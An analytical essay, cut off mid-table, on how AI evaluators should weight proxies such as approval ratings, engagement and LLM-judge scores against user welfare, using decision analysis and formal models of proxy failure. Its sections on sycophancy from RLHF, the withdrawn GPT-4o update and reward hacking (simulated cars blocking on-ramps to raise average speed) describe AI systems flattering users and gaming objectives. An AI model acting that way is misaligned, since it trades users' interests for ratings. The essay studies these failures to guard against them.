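# Do Measures of User Welfare in AI Evaluation Track the Welfare They Stand For?

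## User welfare and the measures that stand in for it

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT revise them often, and each time someone has to judge whether the new version is better for the people who use it. User welfare is how well life goes for the person who uses the system, including effects that outlast the conversation. Nobody can observe it directly, but a company can observe whether users click a thumbs-up, how long they stay, how they answer a questionnaire, and how the model scores on a test. How closely any of these measures tracks user welfare is an open question, and many decisions about training and release depend on the answer.

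Suppose an evaluator, the person or organisation that reads the measurements and decides, has two versions of an assistant and can release only one. In a trial that assigned users to versions at random, version A drew more thumbs-up than version B. In a questionnaire a month later, version B's users reported less loneliness than version A's. Even if both differences are real, they don't settle which version to release, because thumbs-up and loneliness come in different units. More data of the same two kinds would only make the estimate of each difference more precise. To choose, the evaluator needs a view on what they ultimately want for users and how closely each measurement relates to it.

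Decision analysis, the study of how to structure hard choices, has terms for how a measure relates to what it stands for. A *fundamental value* is something the evaluator wants for its own sake, here user welfare. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the evaluator uses in its place, believing that the two go together. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) calls it an indirect measure of an ultimate objective. The *link* is how much the fundamental value changes when somebody changes the proxy, and it is usually uncertain. The *weight* is how much one unit of the proxy counts when the evaluator compares options, roughly the worth of the fundamental value multiplied by the link the evaluator expects.

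A proxy can be a sensible choice. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say a measure should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable, but these properties conflict in practice. A count of thumbs-up is highly operational, since the company already collects it, but it is far from direct. A loneliness score after a month is more direct but much harder to obtain.

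### A value and a belief: the ambulance example

From 2001 the government in England expected ambulance services to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within 8 minutes. The target was meant to save lives, and officials said that meeting it could save as many as 1,800 people under 75 each year who suffer acute heart attacks. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found a basis for this belief in an analysis of Scottish cardiac arrests between 1991 and 1998. Of the patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes, 6% lived to leave hospital. The analysts estimated that 8% to 10% would have done so if crews had reached them in 8 or 5 minutes, which is about two to four more survivors per hundred cardiac arrest patients.

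In the next case, the value of a life stays the same and only what the manager of an ambulance service knows changes. *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus* reports that cardiac arrests outside hospital make up under 5% of the workload. If a fast arrival helped only these patients, two extra survivors per hundred cardiac arrests would mean about one extra survivor per thousand calls of all kinds.

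The manager then reads a review by Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), *Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival*, which gathered 115 studies with 691,056 patients and could not establish an association between response time and survival. Across 27 studies of cardiac arrest outside hospital, the pooled odds ratio was 1.02 (1 means no association), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.21. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence very low. All but two of the 115 studies were observational, and if crews hurry most for the patients most likely to die, a real benefit of speed might not show up in the figures. The review therefore doesn't show that speed is useless, but it gives a manager who had taken the Scottish estimate at face value some reason to pay less for each minute saved, even though the manager cares about lives as much as before.

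*Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* traces the popularity of response time to a 1979 article in which the physician Mickey Eisenberg cautioned that the measure leaves out the moment when resuscitation begins. Bevan and Hamblin report that inspectors found staff at one English ambulance service had "corrected" response times of over 8 minutes to under 8, which improved the proxy without making any ambulance arrive sooner. The value of an improvement in a proxy therefore depends on how people achieved it, and a correlation in old records can't show that.

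People also seem to be bad at separating the value from the belief. Fischer and colleagues had participants judge pollution controls twice, once by cost and resulting illness, and once by cost and emissions, where emissions mattered only as an indirect measure of illness. Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under uncertainty, would prescribe. In the model that best fitted their answers, participants set weights by a general sense of which objectives are important, without working out how much of one they would trade for another. An evaluator who hears "user satisfaction" and thinks of how much users matter could easily give the measure too much weight in the same way.

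### Four proxies for user welfare

Evaluators of AI assistants rely mostly on four kinds of measure.

| Proxy | What the evaluator records | When | The belief that connects it to welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rating | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, or a choice between two answers | Usually moments after reading | People can tell on the spot whether an answer will serve them |
| Engagement | Minutes, messages, return visits | Throughout use, over days or months | People come back to what does them good |
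| Self-report scale | Answers to fixed questions about one's own state, such as loneliness or life satisfaction | At one sitting, sometimes again weeks later | People know how they are faring and report it honestly |
| LLM judge score | A grade that one language model gives to the output of another | Often before release | The criteria describe what is good for users, and the judge applies them well |

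Approval ratings carry information. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI noted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and a programmer whose code fails to run finds out quickly. Ratings are a less reliable guide to welfare when consequences come late. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for assistants built around long-term wellbeing, describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may even be true, but repeated over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and no single rating captures that delay.

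A company that charges by use or wants to keep its subscribers has reason to want engagement whether or not it helps anyone, so a heavy weight on return visits needn't reflect any belief about welfare. Anderson and colleagues point out that less use is sometimes better for the user. Someone who gets a good answer and closes the app can also look the same in the log as someone who gave up.

Self-report scales are the closest evaluators come to asking people directly how their lives are going. The Satisfaction with Life Scale (1985) has people rate their agreement with five general statements about their lives. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, where engagement means absorption in an activity rather than time spent in an app. Anderson and colleagues recommend both for studies, along with voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after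 a conversation. They take seriously the objection that such follow-ups can be sparse, biased and intrusive. Evaluators also can't determine an assistant's effect from a score alone, because people's lives change over a month for many reasons. They need a comparison group, as in the trial of versions A and B.

An LLM judge can score answers without involving users. The evaluator writes criteria, for instance that an answer should sympathise with a distressed person without endorsing a doubtful plan, and the judge applies them to thousands of transcripts. Treating the scores as a measure of welfare assumes that the judge grades as a careful person would and that answers meeting the criteria leave users better off. The evaluator can check the first assumption fairly easily by having people grade a sample of the same transcripts. The second is harder to check because it requires following up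 with users, which the judge was supposed to make unnecessary. Anderson and colleagues favour scoring single answers for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's perspective, but they say researchers would still have to validate these markers against outcomes that matter.

### Three accounts of welfare

This leaves open what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes.

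Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured the value of an experience by its duration and intensity. The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as that of writing a great novel, and you would not know you were plugged in. Many people think plugging in would be a mistake, which suggests that something other than experience matters to them. Hedonists can reply that this intuition is unreliable, and the dispute remains unsettled.

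Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists adopted this view partly for practical reasons, since choices reveal preferences while pleasure is hard to measure and compare. Inferring a user's preference from their choice between two answers applies the same method on a small scale. But adding up satisfied desires gives strange results. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure and causes a strong craving every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. Taking it would satisfy a desire every day, but it's hard to see what reason anyone has to start. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires a person would have if fully informed.

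On the third view, some things are good for people even if they are neither pleasure nor the satisfaction of a desire. Knowledge and friendship are common examples, and some philosophers add autonomy, meaning living one's own life reflectively and with good information. Critics find it elitist to tell people that something is good for them when they neither enjoy it nor want it. One reply is a hybrid view, on which these goods benefit a person only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

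Whether a user's satisfaction with an answer is part of their welfare or only a proxy for it depends on the theory of welfare. For a hedonist, the pleasure of reading a welcome reply is a small part of welfare, so a thumbs-up partly records welfare itself. It is also a proxy for whatever pleasure and pain come later. For a desire theorist, satisfaction is mostly evidence that the user got what they wanted, and that evidence can be misleading. If a man asks whether two of his medicines are safe to take together and gets a friendly, confident, wrong answer, he may be satisfied even though he wanted the truth and didn't get it. On a list account, satisfaction is also a proxy, unless pleasure is on the list.

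How to interpret the loneliness score also depends on the evaluator's theory of welfare. A hedonist counts a drop in loneliness as a gain in itself, because loneliness hurts. An evaluator whose list of goods includes friendship will treat the score as a proxy for the state of a person's friendships, and a poor one if version B's users feel less lonely because they talk to the assistant every evening instead of to their friends. The choice between the two versions therefore depends partly on philosophy. A hedonist would weigh some moments of pleasure with A against a month of feeling less alone with B, and would probably release B. An evaluator with a list of goods would first want to know whether B's users were seeing more people. An evaluator who equates welfare with satisfied preferences might point to the thumbs-up for A, but would then have to ask whether users would still prefer A if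 they knew how the month had gone.

### How ratings enter training and release

Developers use approval ratings to train models as well as to evaluate them. They start with a base model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on people's choices between candidate answers. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these choices, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and says that their relative weighting shapes how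 the finished model behaves. The weight given to a proxy is therefore a setting in training, whether or not anyone has examined the belief behind it.

OpenAI runs a candidate model through sets of test questions, which it describes as a proxy for usefulness, has experienced staff talk to it, and checks its safety. It then gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The same kind of rating can therefore serve both as a target in training and as a reason to release the model. If training on thumbs-up ratings has made a model sycophantic, so that it flatters and agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, a test that counts thumbs-up ratings may well favour that model. OpenAI found this with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days.

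## How much weight a proxy deserves, and when new evidence should change it

A developer who combines several reward signals in training must choose how much weight to give each one, and so must an evaluator who compares two finished versions. Decision analysts worked out a rule for this in the 1970s. They ask what the decision-maker wants and how each option would probably affect it, then derive a proxy's weight from the answers.

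### From the value to the weight

*Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) splits a decision into two models. The *impact model* covers beliefs, listing each option's possible consequences and their probabilities. The *preference model* covers values, giving each consequence a *utility*, a number for how much the decision-maker wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its consequences' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and the decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Keeney complained that most environmental studies stopped after the impact model and left officials to weigh the consequences in their heads. An evaluator who puts thumbs-up, return visits and benchmark scores in separate columns has not even built an impact model, since none of those columns is a prediction about users' lives.

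The standard textbook of the method is Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Applied to a proxy, the method makes the utility of a proxy level equal to the expected utility of the outcomes that go with it:

U(p) = P(w₁ | p) × u(w₁) + P(w₂ | p) × u(w₂) + …

Here p is a level of approval, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the possible levels of welfare. The term u(w) is how much the evaluator values welfare level w, and P(w | p) is how likely they think that level is when approval is p.

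The formula becomes much simpler if every unit of welfare is worth the same and every point of approval adds the same expected amount of welfare. Then:

weight of the proxy = (weight of the fundamental value × expected link) + worth of the proxy in itself

The last term is zero for a pure proxy. On a hedonist view of welfare, it can be positive unless the link already includes the pleasure of reading the reply.

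A measure's weight also depends on its units. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states that weights in a weighted sum must be proportional to the relative value of a one-unit change in each measure. "Satisfaction matters twice as much as speed" therefore doesn't set the weights, because it doesn't specify how many points of satisfaction are worth how many seconds. If the evaluator switches from recording approval in percentage points to a fraction between 0 and 1, the weight per unit must be 100 times larger.

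Adding up weighted measures rests on an assumption, and Keeney gives conditions under which it is nearly right. Roughly, neither the trade-off between any two measures nor the decision-maker's attitude to gambles can depend on the levels of the other measures. Utility is then a weighted sum or a closely related product. With proxies, these conditions can fail even when the values are simple, because the link between proxy and welfare can vary. Suppose soothing replies help users who have friends to talk to and harm users who have nobody else. A point of approval is then worth something different in each group, so no single weight fits both. Keeney's remedy for such cases is to use separate functions for separate regions, which here would mean a separate weight for each group.

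### Why the link has to be causal

"The probability of that welfare given that approval" could mean the welfare an evaluator would predict after *seeing* a certain approval rating, or the welfare that would follow if a developer *brought about* that rating. Decisions about what to train or release depend on the second, causal meaning, but usage logs mostly provide evidence about the first.

Suppose half of all conversations are about easy questions and half about hard ones. Users get what they need on easy questions, so approval is 2 points higher and welfare 1 unit higher than on hard ones. Across the log, each extra point of approval goes with an extra half unit of welfare. The developer then trains the assistant to open every answer with a compliment, which raises approval by 2 points but leaves the rest of each answer the same. Based on the log, the developer would expect welfare to rise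 by 1 unit, but users are no better off, because the difference in welfare came from how hard the questions were, and compliments don't change that.

A change to the assistant can affect both users' welfare and their ratings, but a thumbs-up doesn't itself make the user better off. The link between approval and welfare is therefore the change in welfare that comes with one more point of approval when the developer raises approval in a particular way. A randomised trial can measure this link for one way of raising approval. For example, if users of a new version give 2 more points of approval and fare 0.4 units better than users of the old one, the link for that change is 0.2. The next change may work differently, so an evaluator who wants a link for future versions needs trials of several kinds of change.

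Nuclear planners measured a site's radiation burden as a dose, a proxy for illness and death, and added the dose from routine releases to the expected dose from accidents. Baecher (1975), in *Comments on Decision Objectives and Attributes for the Nuclear Siting Study*, objected that the two sources lead to illness and death in different ways. Analysts should therefore work out the utility of each before combining them. In AI evaluation, user approval that comes from working code should likewise be valued separately from approval that comes from compliments, even though a point of either adds the same amount to the total.

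### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator is considering an update that would raise approval by one point, and sees two possibilities. In the *helpful case*, users approve because the answers serve them better, and each point adds 0.5 units of welfare per user. In the *flattery case*, users approve because the assistant tells them what they want to hear, and each point removes 1.0 unit. The evaluator gives the helpful case a probability of 0.8 and the flattery case 0.2. The expected link is

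0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = +0.2

If a unit of welfare has a weight of 1 and approval has no value of its own, approval also has a weight of +0.2. On this evidence, the evaluator should release the update.

Then the results of a follow-up study arrive. Users of the updated assistant were more likely than other users to regret decisions they had talked over with it. The evaluator thinks such a study would find this 80% of the time in the flattery case and 20% of the time in the helpful case, so the finding is four times as likely if the flattery case is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, says to multiply the old odds by this ratio. The odds were 4 to 1 in favour of the helpful case, and now they are even. The expected link becomes

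0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = −0.25

The evaluator should now count a point of approval *against* a version, although they value welfare as much as before. The link is zero when the helpful case has a probability of two thirds, or odds of 2 to 1, so any finding more than twice as likely in the flattery case as in the helpful case would have been enough to make the link negative.

If approval has some worth in itself, it takes stronger evidence to make its weight negative. Suppose the evaluator values the pleasure of a welcome reply at 0.1 per point, in addition to the value approval has through its link to welfare. The weight is then +0.3 before the study and −0.15 after it, and the finding must be about 2.7 times as likely in the flattery case as otherwise to bring the weight down to zero.

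Baecher described a similar history for radiation standards. National exposure standards had changed as scientists learned more about radiation's effects, but he doubted that people's preferences about illness and death had changed nearly as much. He concluded that preferences over proxies go out of date faster than preferences over what the proxies stand for. An evaluator who writes down only "approval: +0.2" can't tell later which part of that number to revise. If the two cases and their probabilities are also on record, the evaluator can update the weight when a new study is published, without reconsidering how much welfare matters.

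### What a study is worth

Before the regret study, the evaluator would have released the update for an expected gain of 0.2. Suppose a study could first have settled which case was true. With probability 0.8 it would have confirmed the helpful case, and the evaluator would have released the update and gained 0.5. With probability 0.2 it would have revealed the flattery case, and the evaluator would have kept the old version and lost nothing. The expected gain would have risen from 0.2 to 0.4, so settling the question would have been worth 0.2 units per user for each point of approval. Decision analysts call this increase the *value of information*.

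Real studies are worth less because they can mislead. The regret study had a 32% chance of an unfavourable result, after which the evaluator keeps the old version. After a favourable result, the helpful case would have a probability of 94% and the link would be about +0.41. The evaluator therefore expects an average gain of 0.28 with the study and 0.2 without it, so the study is worth 0.08. A weaker study that detects harm 60% of the time in the flattery case and wrongly reports it 40% of the time in the helpful case would be worth nothing here. The link would stay positive even after an unfavourable result, so the evaluator would release the update either way.

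| Probability of the helpful case | Expected link per point | Value of settling the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | −0.70 | 0.10 |

A decisive study is worth most when the expected link is zero and the evaluator has no reason to prefer either option. After the regret study, a decisive study would be worth 0.25, more than before, even though the evaluator has already learned something. These figures are per user and per point, so they can justify an expensive study when many people use the assistant. But they don't include the benefit users would miss if the study delayed a helpful update by, say, two months.

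### Updates that change the weight

The regret study changed the weight by changing the expected link. It did this by shifting probability between the cases, but evidence can also change the expected link by changing the size of an effect within a case. If the evaluator had kept the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2 but learned that flattery does twice the harm they had assumed, the expected link would have fallen from 0.2 to zero.

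Noise in the proxy changes the weight too. Suppose a developer has many candidate versions whose effects on welfare differ with a variance of 1. Each version's approval score equals its effect on welfare plus random noise that has nothing to do with welfare. If the noise also has a variance of 1, half of the variation in scores comes from welfare. The best linear estimate is then that a version scoring one point above average is half a unit better:

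slope = variance of welfare ÷ (variance of welfare + variance of noise) = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5

With a noise variance of 3, the slope is 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. A noisier score deserves less weight because a high score is more likely to be due to luck. The evaluator can use this slope as an expected link, even though it comes from a correlation, because the correlation holds across the versions the developer could release. A correlation across users or conversations would not justify this use.

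Collecting more ratings can restore some of the lost weight if the noise comes from the moods of individual raters. Three times as many ratings would then cut the variance from 3 to 1 and bring the slope back up to 0.5. More ratings won't help if the noise comes from something all raters share, such as a liking for confident answers.

A direct measure of welfare also reduces the weight of approval. If the evaluator knew exactly how each version affected users' lives, approval would add no information about welfare, and its weight would fall to whatever it is worth in itself. In practice, direct measures are noisy too. Suppose the version of the example with a noise variance of 1 also includes a follow-up questionnaire, whose noise has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to the noise in approval. The slope for approval then drops from 1/2 to 1/6, and the slope for the questionnaire is 2/3.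 Approval keeps its old weight until the questionnaire results come in, which may be why teams that release often still find it attractive.

Whether to seek a more direct measure is therefore a separate decision, and Keeney and Gregory provide a model for choosing among natural, proxy and constructed measures. A natural measure follows immediately from the objective. In Baecher's example, a plant aims to release less heat, and the natural measure is the amount of heat released. A constructed measure is a scale that people devise for the purpose. User welfare has no obvious natural measure, so the choice is mostly between proxies and constructed scales such as questionnaires, which can themselves be proxies.

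### News that leaves the weight alone

Some seemingly relevant findings about users shouldn't change the proxy's weight. Suppose a survey finds that users are half a unit better off than the evaluator had assumed, whichever version they use. This adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and doesn't change how approval relates to welfare. The finding would matter only if a unit of welfare counted for more among people who are badly off. Even then, it would change the weight given to welfare, not the link between approval and welfare.

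Evidence about people or situations outside the decision shouldn't change a proxy's weight. A white paper from NAEMT, an American association of emergency medical technicians, reports that response times have little or no effect on how patients fare in most emergency calls, and that only 6.9% of patients need a potentially lifesaving intervention. This matters a great deal to a manager setting one response-time target for all calls, but a manager deciding only where to station crews for cardiac arrests can set it aside. Similarly, a finding that flattery harms teenagers who use an assistant for company needn't change the weight given to approval in evaluating a tool for accountants, unless the evaluator suspects that accountants approve of answers for the same reasons. Evidence that approval stops tracking welfare above 95% also has no bearing on a choice between versions rated at 70% and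 72%.

Greater uncertainty can leave the weight unchanged. Suppose the evaluator learns that the stakes are higher than they thought, so that each point of approval adds 2.0 units in the helpful case and removes 7.0 in the flattery case, with the same probabilities as at the start. The expected link is 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.2 × 7.0, which is still +0.2, so the weight stays the same. But a study that settled the question would now be worth 1.4 units per point instead of 0.2, so when uncertainty widens, it is often right to investigate before deciding.

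One of the two exceptions is risk aversion, which means preferring a sure result to a gamble with the same average. Keeney's example is a choice between losing half the fish in a stream for certain and an equal chance of losing all or none. The expected loss is the same, but most people would prefer the certain one. An evaluator who counts each unit of lost welfare as heavily as two units gained would give approval a weight of zero in the original example (0.8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 × 1.0) and −1.2 in the version with higher stakes. Having many users doesn't spread this risk, because if the flattery case is true, it is true for all of them.

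The other exception is heavy optimisation. The expected link between approval and welfare is an average over the ways approval might rise, but training hard for approval favours the ways that raise it most easily, and flattery may be one of them. The more the link varies between these ways, the further the actual link can fall below the average, as formal models of proxies show in more detail.

### When evaluators can't state the probabilities

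A critic could say that nobody knows whether the flattery case has a probability of 0.2, and that writing the number down only makes a guess look like a measurement. According to Fischer and colleagues, Keeney and Raiffa themselves raised a similar concern, arguing that judging a proxy's utility takes complex inferences that people may not be able to make consistently.

But an evaluator who refuses to state a probability still uses one. In the example, a weight of +0.2 makes sense only if the helpful case has a probability of 0.8. A weight of +0.5, which treats every point of approval as a pure gain, implies certainty that the flattery case is false. Few people would defend that certainty if asked, but a team can adopt the weight without noticing the assumption.

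A range of probabilities is often enough to make a decision. Suppose the evaluator can only place the probability of the helpful case between 0.7 and 0.9. The expected link then lies between +0.05 and +0.35, which is positive throughout. If the only question is whether to release an update that raises approval, the answer is yes, and a more exact probability wouldn't change it. Checking how far a conclusion depends on its inputs is called *sensitivity analysis*.

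The evaluator can also work backwards from the decision. Suppose version A leads version B by 2 points of approval, B's users are less lonely by an amount the evaluator values at 0.3 units of welfare, and, for now, the two measures cover separate parts of welfare. A is the better choice only if each point of approval is worth more than 0.15 units, which requires a probability above about 77% that approval reflects real help. The evaluator can judge whether the probability is above that threshold without estimating it exactly. The range of 0.7 to 0.9 settled the release question, but it doesn't settle this one because it includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold. The weaker study, which had no value for the earlier decision, could help here because an unfavourable result would lower the value of each point of approval to about 0.09 units and switch the choice to B.

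Simulations provide some support for thinking through objectives before setting weights. In *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, Butler, Dyer and Jia (2006) had a simulated decision-maker either weight a given list of measures directly or first use them to predict how each option would do on its objectives, then weight the objectives. The two-step method produced less error, unless there were only a few measures and objectives. An evaluator who splits welfare into pleasure, friendship and autonomy therefore has more to gain from it than one with four proxies and a single objective called "welfare", who may fall under that exception. The errors were simulated, so the results don't establish how well people at AI companies would judge the links between measures and objectives.

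Baecher recommended the two-step method, but allowed analysts to ask for preferences over exposure directly if they can't connect exposure to illness by probabilities, or if the decision-maker understands intuitively what a dose means. Keeney describes a study of nuclear plants on the New England coast that used four proxies this way, including the number of people living within fifteen miles and the temperature of the released cooling water. The analyst obtained utilities over these proxies from people who knew the interests of environmentalists, utility companies, regulators and local residents. This saves effort, but someone who dislikes having many people near a plant might be thinking of routine exposure, accidents or evacuation, and analysts can't tell from the utility alone which evidence should change that person's mind.

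None of these replies helps with an explanation the evaluator hasn't thought of. For example, approval might rise because the assistant has become better at steering users away from questions it handles badly. Varying the probability of the flattery case from 0.1 to 0.3 would not reveal this. A sensitivity analysis can show that a decision is robust to errors in its inputs, but the evaluator still has to look for explanations missing from the list.

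### Counting the same welfare twice

A good set of measures should be "nonoverlapping", according to Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977) in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*. A proxy and the value it stands for overlap by design, so an evaluator who scores both can count the same benefit twice.

Suppose a long trial has accurately measured the welfare effects of two versions. The first raises approval by 3 points and welfare by 0.1 units. The second leaves approval unchanged and raises welfare by 0.5 units, so it is better by 0.4. If the evaluator keeps the old weight of 0.2 on approval and adds the result to the measured welfare, the first version scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and beats the second, which scores 0.5. The evaluator used the weight to predict welfare from approval, and should drop it once welfare itself has been accurately measured.

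Partial overlap is harder to spot. The comparison of A and B treated approval and loneliness as separate, but approval might track welfare largely because people feel less alone after a reply they like. Suppose 0.15 of the expected link of 0.2 works through loneliness. The questionnaire already measures that part, so approval should get a weight of only 0.05. A's 2-point lead is then worth 0.1 units instead of 0.4, which puts B, at 0.3, clearly ahead.

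Proxies can also overlap. Suppose approval and return visits each equal welfare plus noise, with all variances at 1. Alone, each should get a weight of 0.5. Using both at 0.5 would credit a version that gains a point on each with a full unit of welfare. If their noise is independent, each should instead get a weight of one third, which credits that version with two thirds of a unit. If their noise is identical, for instance because flattery raises both equally, the second measure adds no information and the weights should still total 0.5. So agreement among proxies is strong evidence only to the extent that their errors have different causes.

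## Models of how a proxy and the value behind it come apart

Heavy optimisation can weaken or reverse the link between approval and welfare. The general form of this worry is *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. *Proxy failure* is the case in which raising a proxy lowers the fundamental value behind it. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* takes the term from *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* by John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024).

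Goodhart's law has exceptions, since people often improve things using imperfect measures. Formal models specify what must be true for a proxy to fail, and an evaluator can then ask whether those conditions hold for an assistant and its users.

### Goods that the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a designer who cares about several features of the world but gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, and each has a minimum level. All the features use limited resources, so at some point increasing one means reducing another. The system then maximizes its objective.

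In their example, the designers of a content recommendation service care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but they put only the first two into the objective. The total of all four rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the objective contains any other pair.

In the state that maximizes the system's objective, every feature the objective omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve a feature the objective includes, which would raise the objective further.

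Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, which could stand for how pleasant and how accurate an assistant's replies are. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can go below 0, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Suppose the assistant starts at x = 3 and y = 3, and training uses up the spare resources before it reduces accuracy.

| Stage | x (proxy) | y (omitted) | True utility |
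|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some y traded for x | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Most of the damage comes at the end, where raising x by the last quarter of a unit lowers y by two units. Now suppose the assistant starts at x = 2 and y = 2. On the same kind of path, utility rises from 4 to 6 and then falls to 4.25, slightly above where it began. The proxy, the limits and the end point are unchanged, so whether full optimisation did harm depends only on the starting point. A developer whose assistant already serves people well has more to lose by training on a partial measure than one whose assistant serves them poorly.

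### When leaving something out does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that optimising a partial objective can push utility below any given level. This result depends on a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For every level of utility, the states that the resources allow, ignoring the floors, and that have at least that much utility must form a set that is closed (it includes its own boundary) and bounded. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must either exhaust the resources or bring utility below that level.

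Neth finds this condition too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm. The theorem applies only if the floor of some omitted feature is low enough. In the example, Compactness holds, but an assistant that starts at (2, 2) still ends up better off because the floor on y limits the loss. If that floor were −1, x would end at about 4.29 and utility at 3.29, below the starting value of 4. If it were −10, utility would end near −5.7.

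Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that keeps utility between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same and maximising x is still as bad an idea, but Compactness no longer holds. For the same reason, the theorem would not apply to an evaluator who treats welfare as running from 0 to 10, although their proxy could fail just as badly.

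A proxy can also leave out something of value without causing harm. In another of Neth's cases, resources allow x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The proxy ignores x, but giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the best state for the proxy is also the best state overall.

He proposes two conditions in place of Compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their floors, so under this condition it cannot reach a best state. *Actual Balance*, which is stricter, holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Full optimisation then ends in a state worse than today's.

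The example meets Minimal Balance wherever the assistant starts, because x and y are both about 3.32 in the best state. It meets Actual Balance if the assistant starts at (3, 3), where no state with y = 0 is as good as the starting state, but not if it starts at (2, 2). Actual Balance also has a practical advantage, because it depends only on how states rank. An evaluator doesn't need a welfare scale to ask whether users would be worse off than now if an assistant's accuracy fell to its minimum, however pleasant its replies became.

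Neth also quantifies the failure. The best feasible utility in the example is about 6.64, and maximising x falls 2.4 units short of it. Measuring and maximising true utility is therefore worth doing if it would use up less than 2.4 units of utility. Compared with the status quo, maximising x loses 1.75 units from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2).

These results describe the end point of optimisation, but not how soon problems begin. They also depend on goods competing for limited resources. A reply has limited room, for example, so reassurance can crowd out a warning. But if an assistant could stay accurate without becoming less charming, training for charm would not tend to reduce its accuracy. The model is therefore most worrying for goods that compete with approval, such as telling users things they don't want to hear.

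Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the objective as optimisation goes on. As Neth describes it, the designer always targets the features that currently matter most and least per unit of resources and holds the others fixed, so that the system only takes resources from where they do little good. Neth objects that a designer who could measure every feature and its effect on utility wouldn't need a proxy. He is more sympathetic to the modest rule of optimising the proxy, watching whether things get better or worse, and stopping when they get worse. In the table, that would mean stopping near 6.58. Somebody still has to notice the decline, and Neth admits that harm may arrive late or have other causes. A developer who measures welfare directly and repeatedly during training, with a comparison group, can follow this rule better than one who measures it once at the end.

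### Correlations that hold only under ordinary behaviour

A proxy might not be part of the value at all. Evaluators often adopt one because it has correlated with the value in the past. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this correlation into its definition, starting from a *base policy*, the way a system behaves before anyone optimises it. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. As with Actual Balance, the standard is the status quo, so a mediocre optimised system doesn't count as reward hacking if it does at least as well as the base policy.

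One of Laidlaw and colleagues' cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence many human drivers. The true aim is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed accompanies shorter commutes when cars drive roughly as people do. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised for speed, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway on-ramps. This raised the average because traffic already on the motorway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps stood still indefinitely.

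The correlation misled because human drivers hardly ever stop for good on a ramp, and rare behaviour has little effect on a correlation. The same thing can happen with an assistant, as in this invented case:

| Kind of reply | Share under the old version | Approval | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering | 1% | 2 | −1 |

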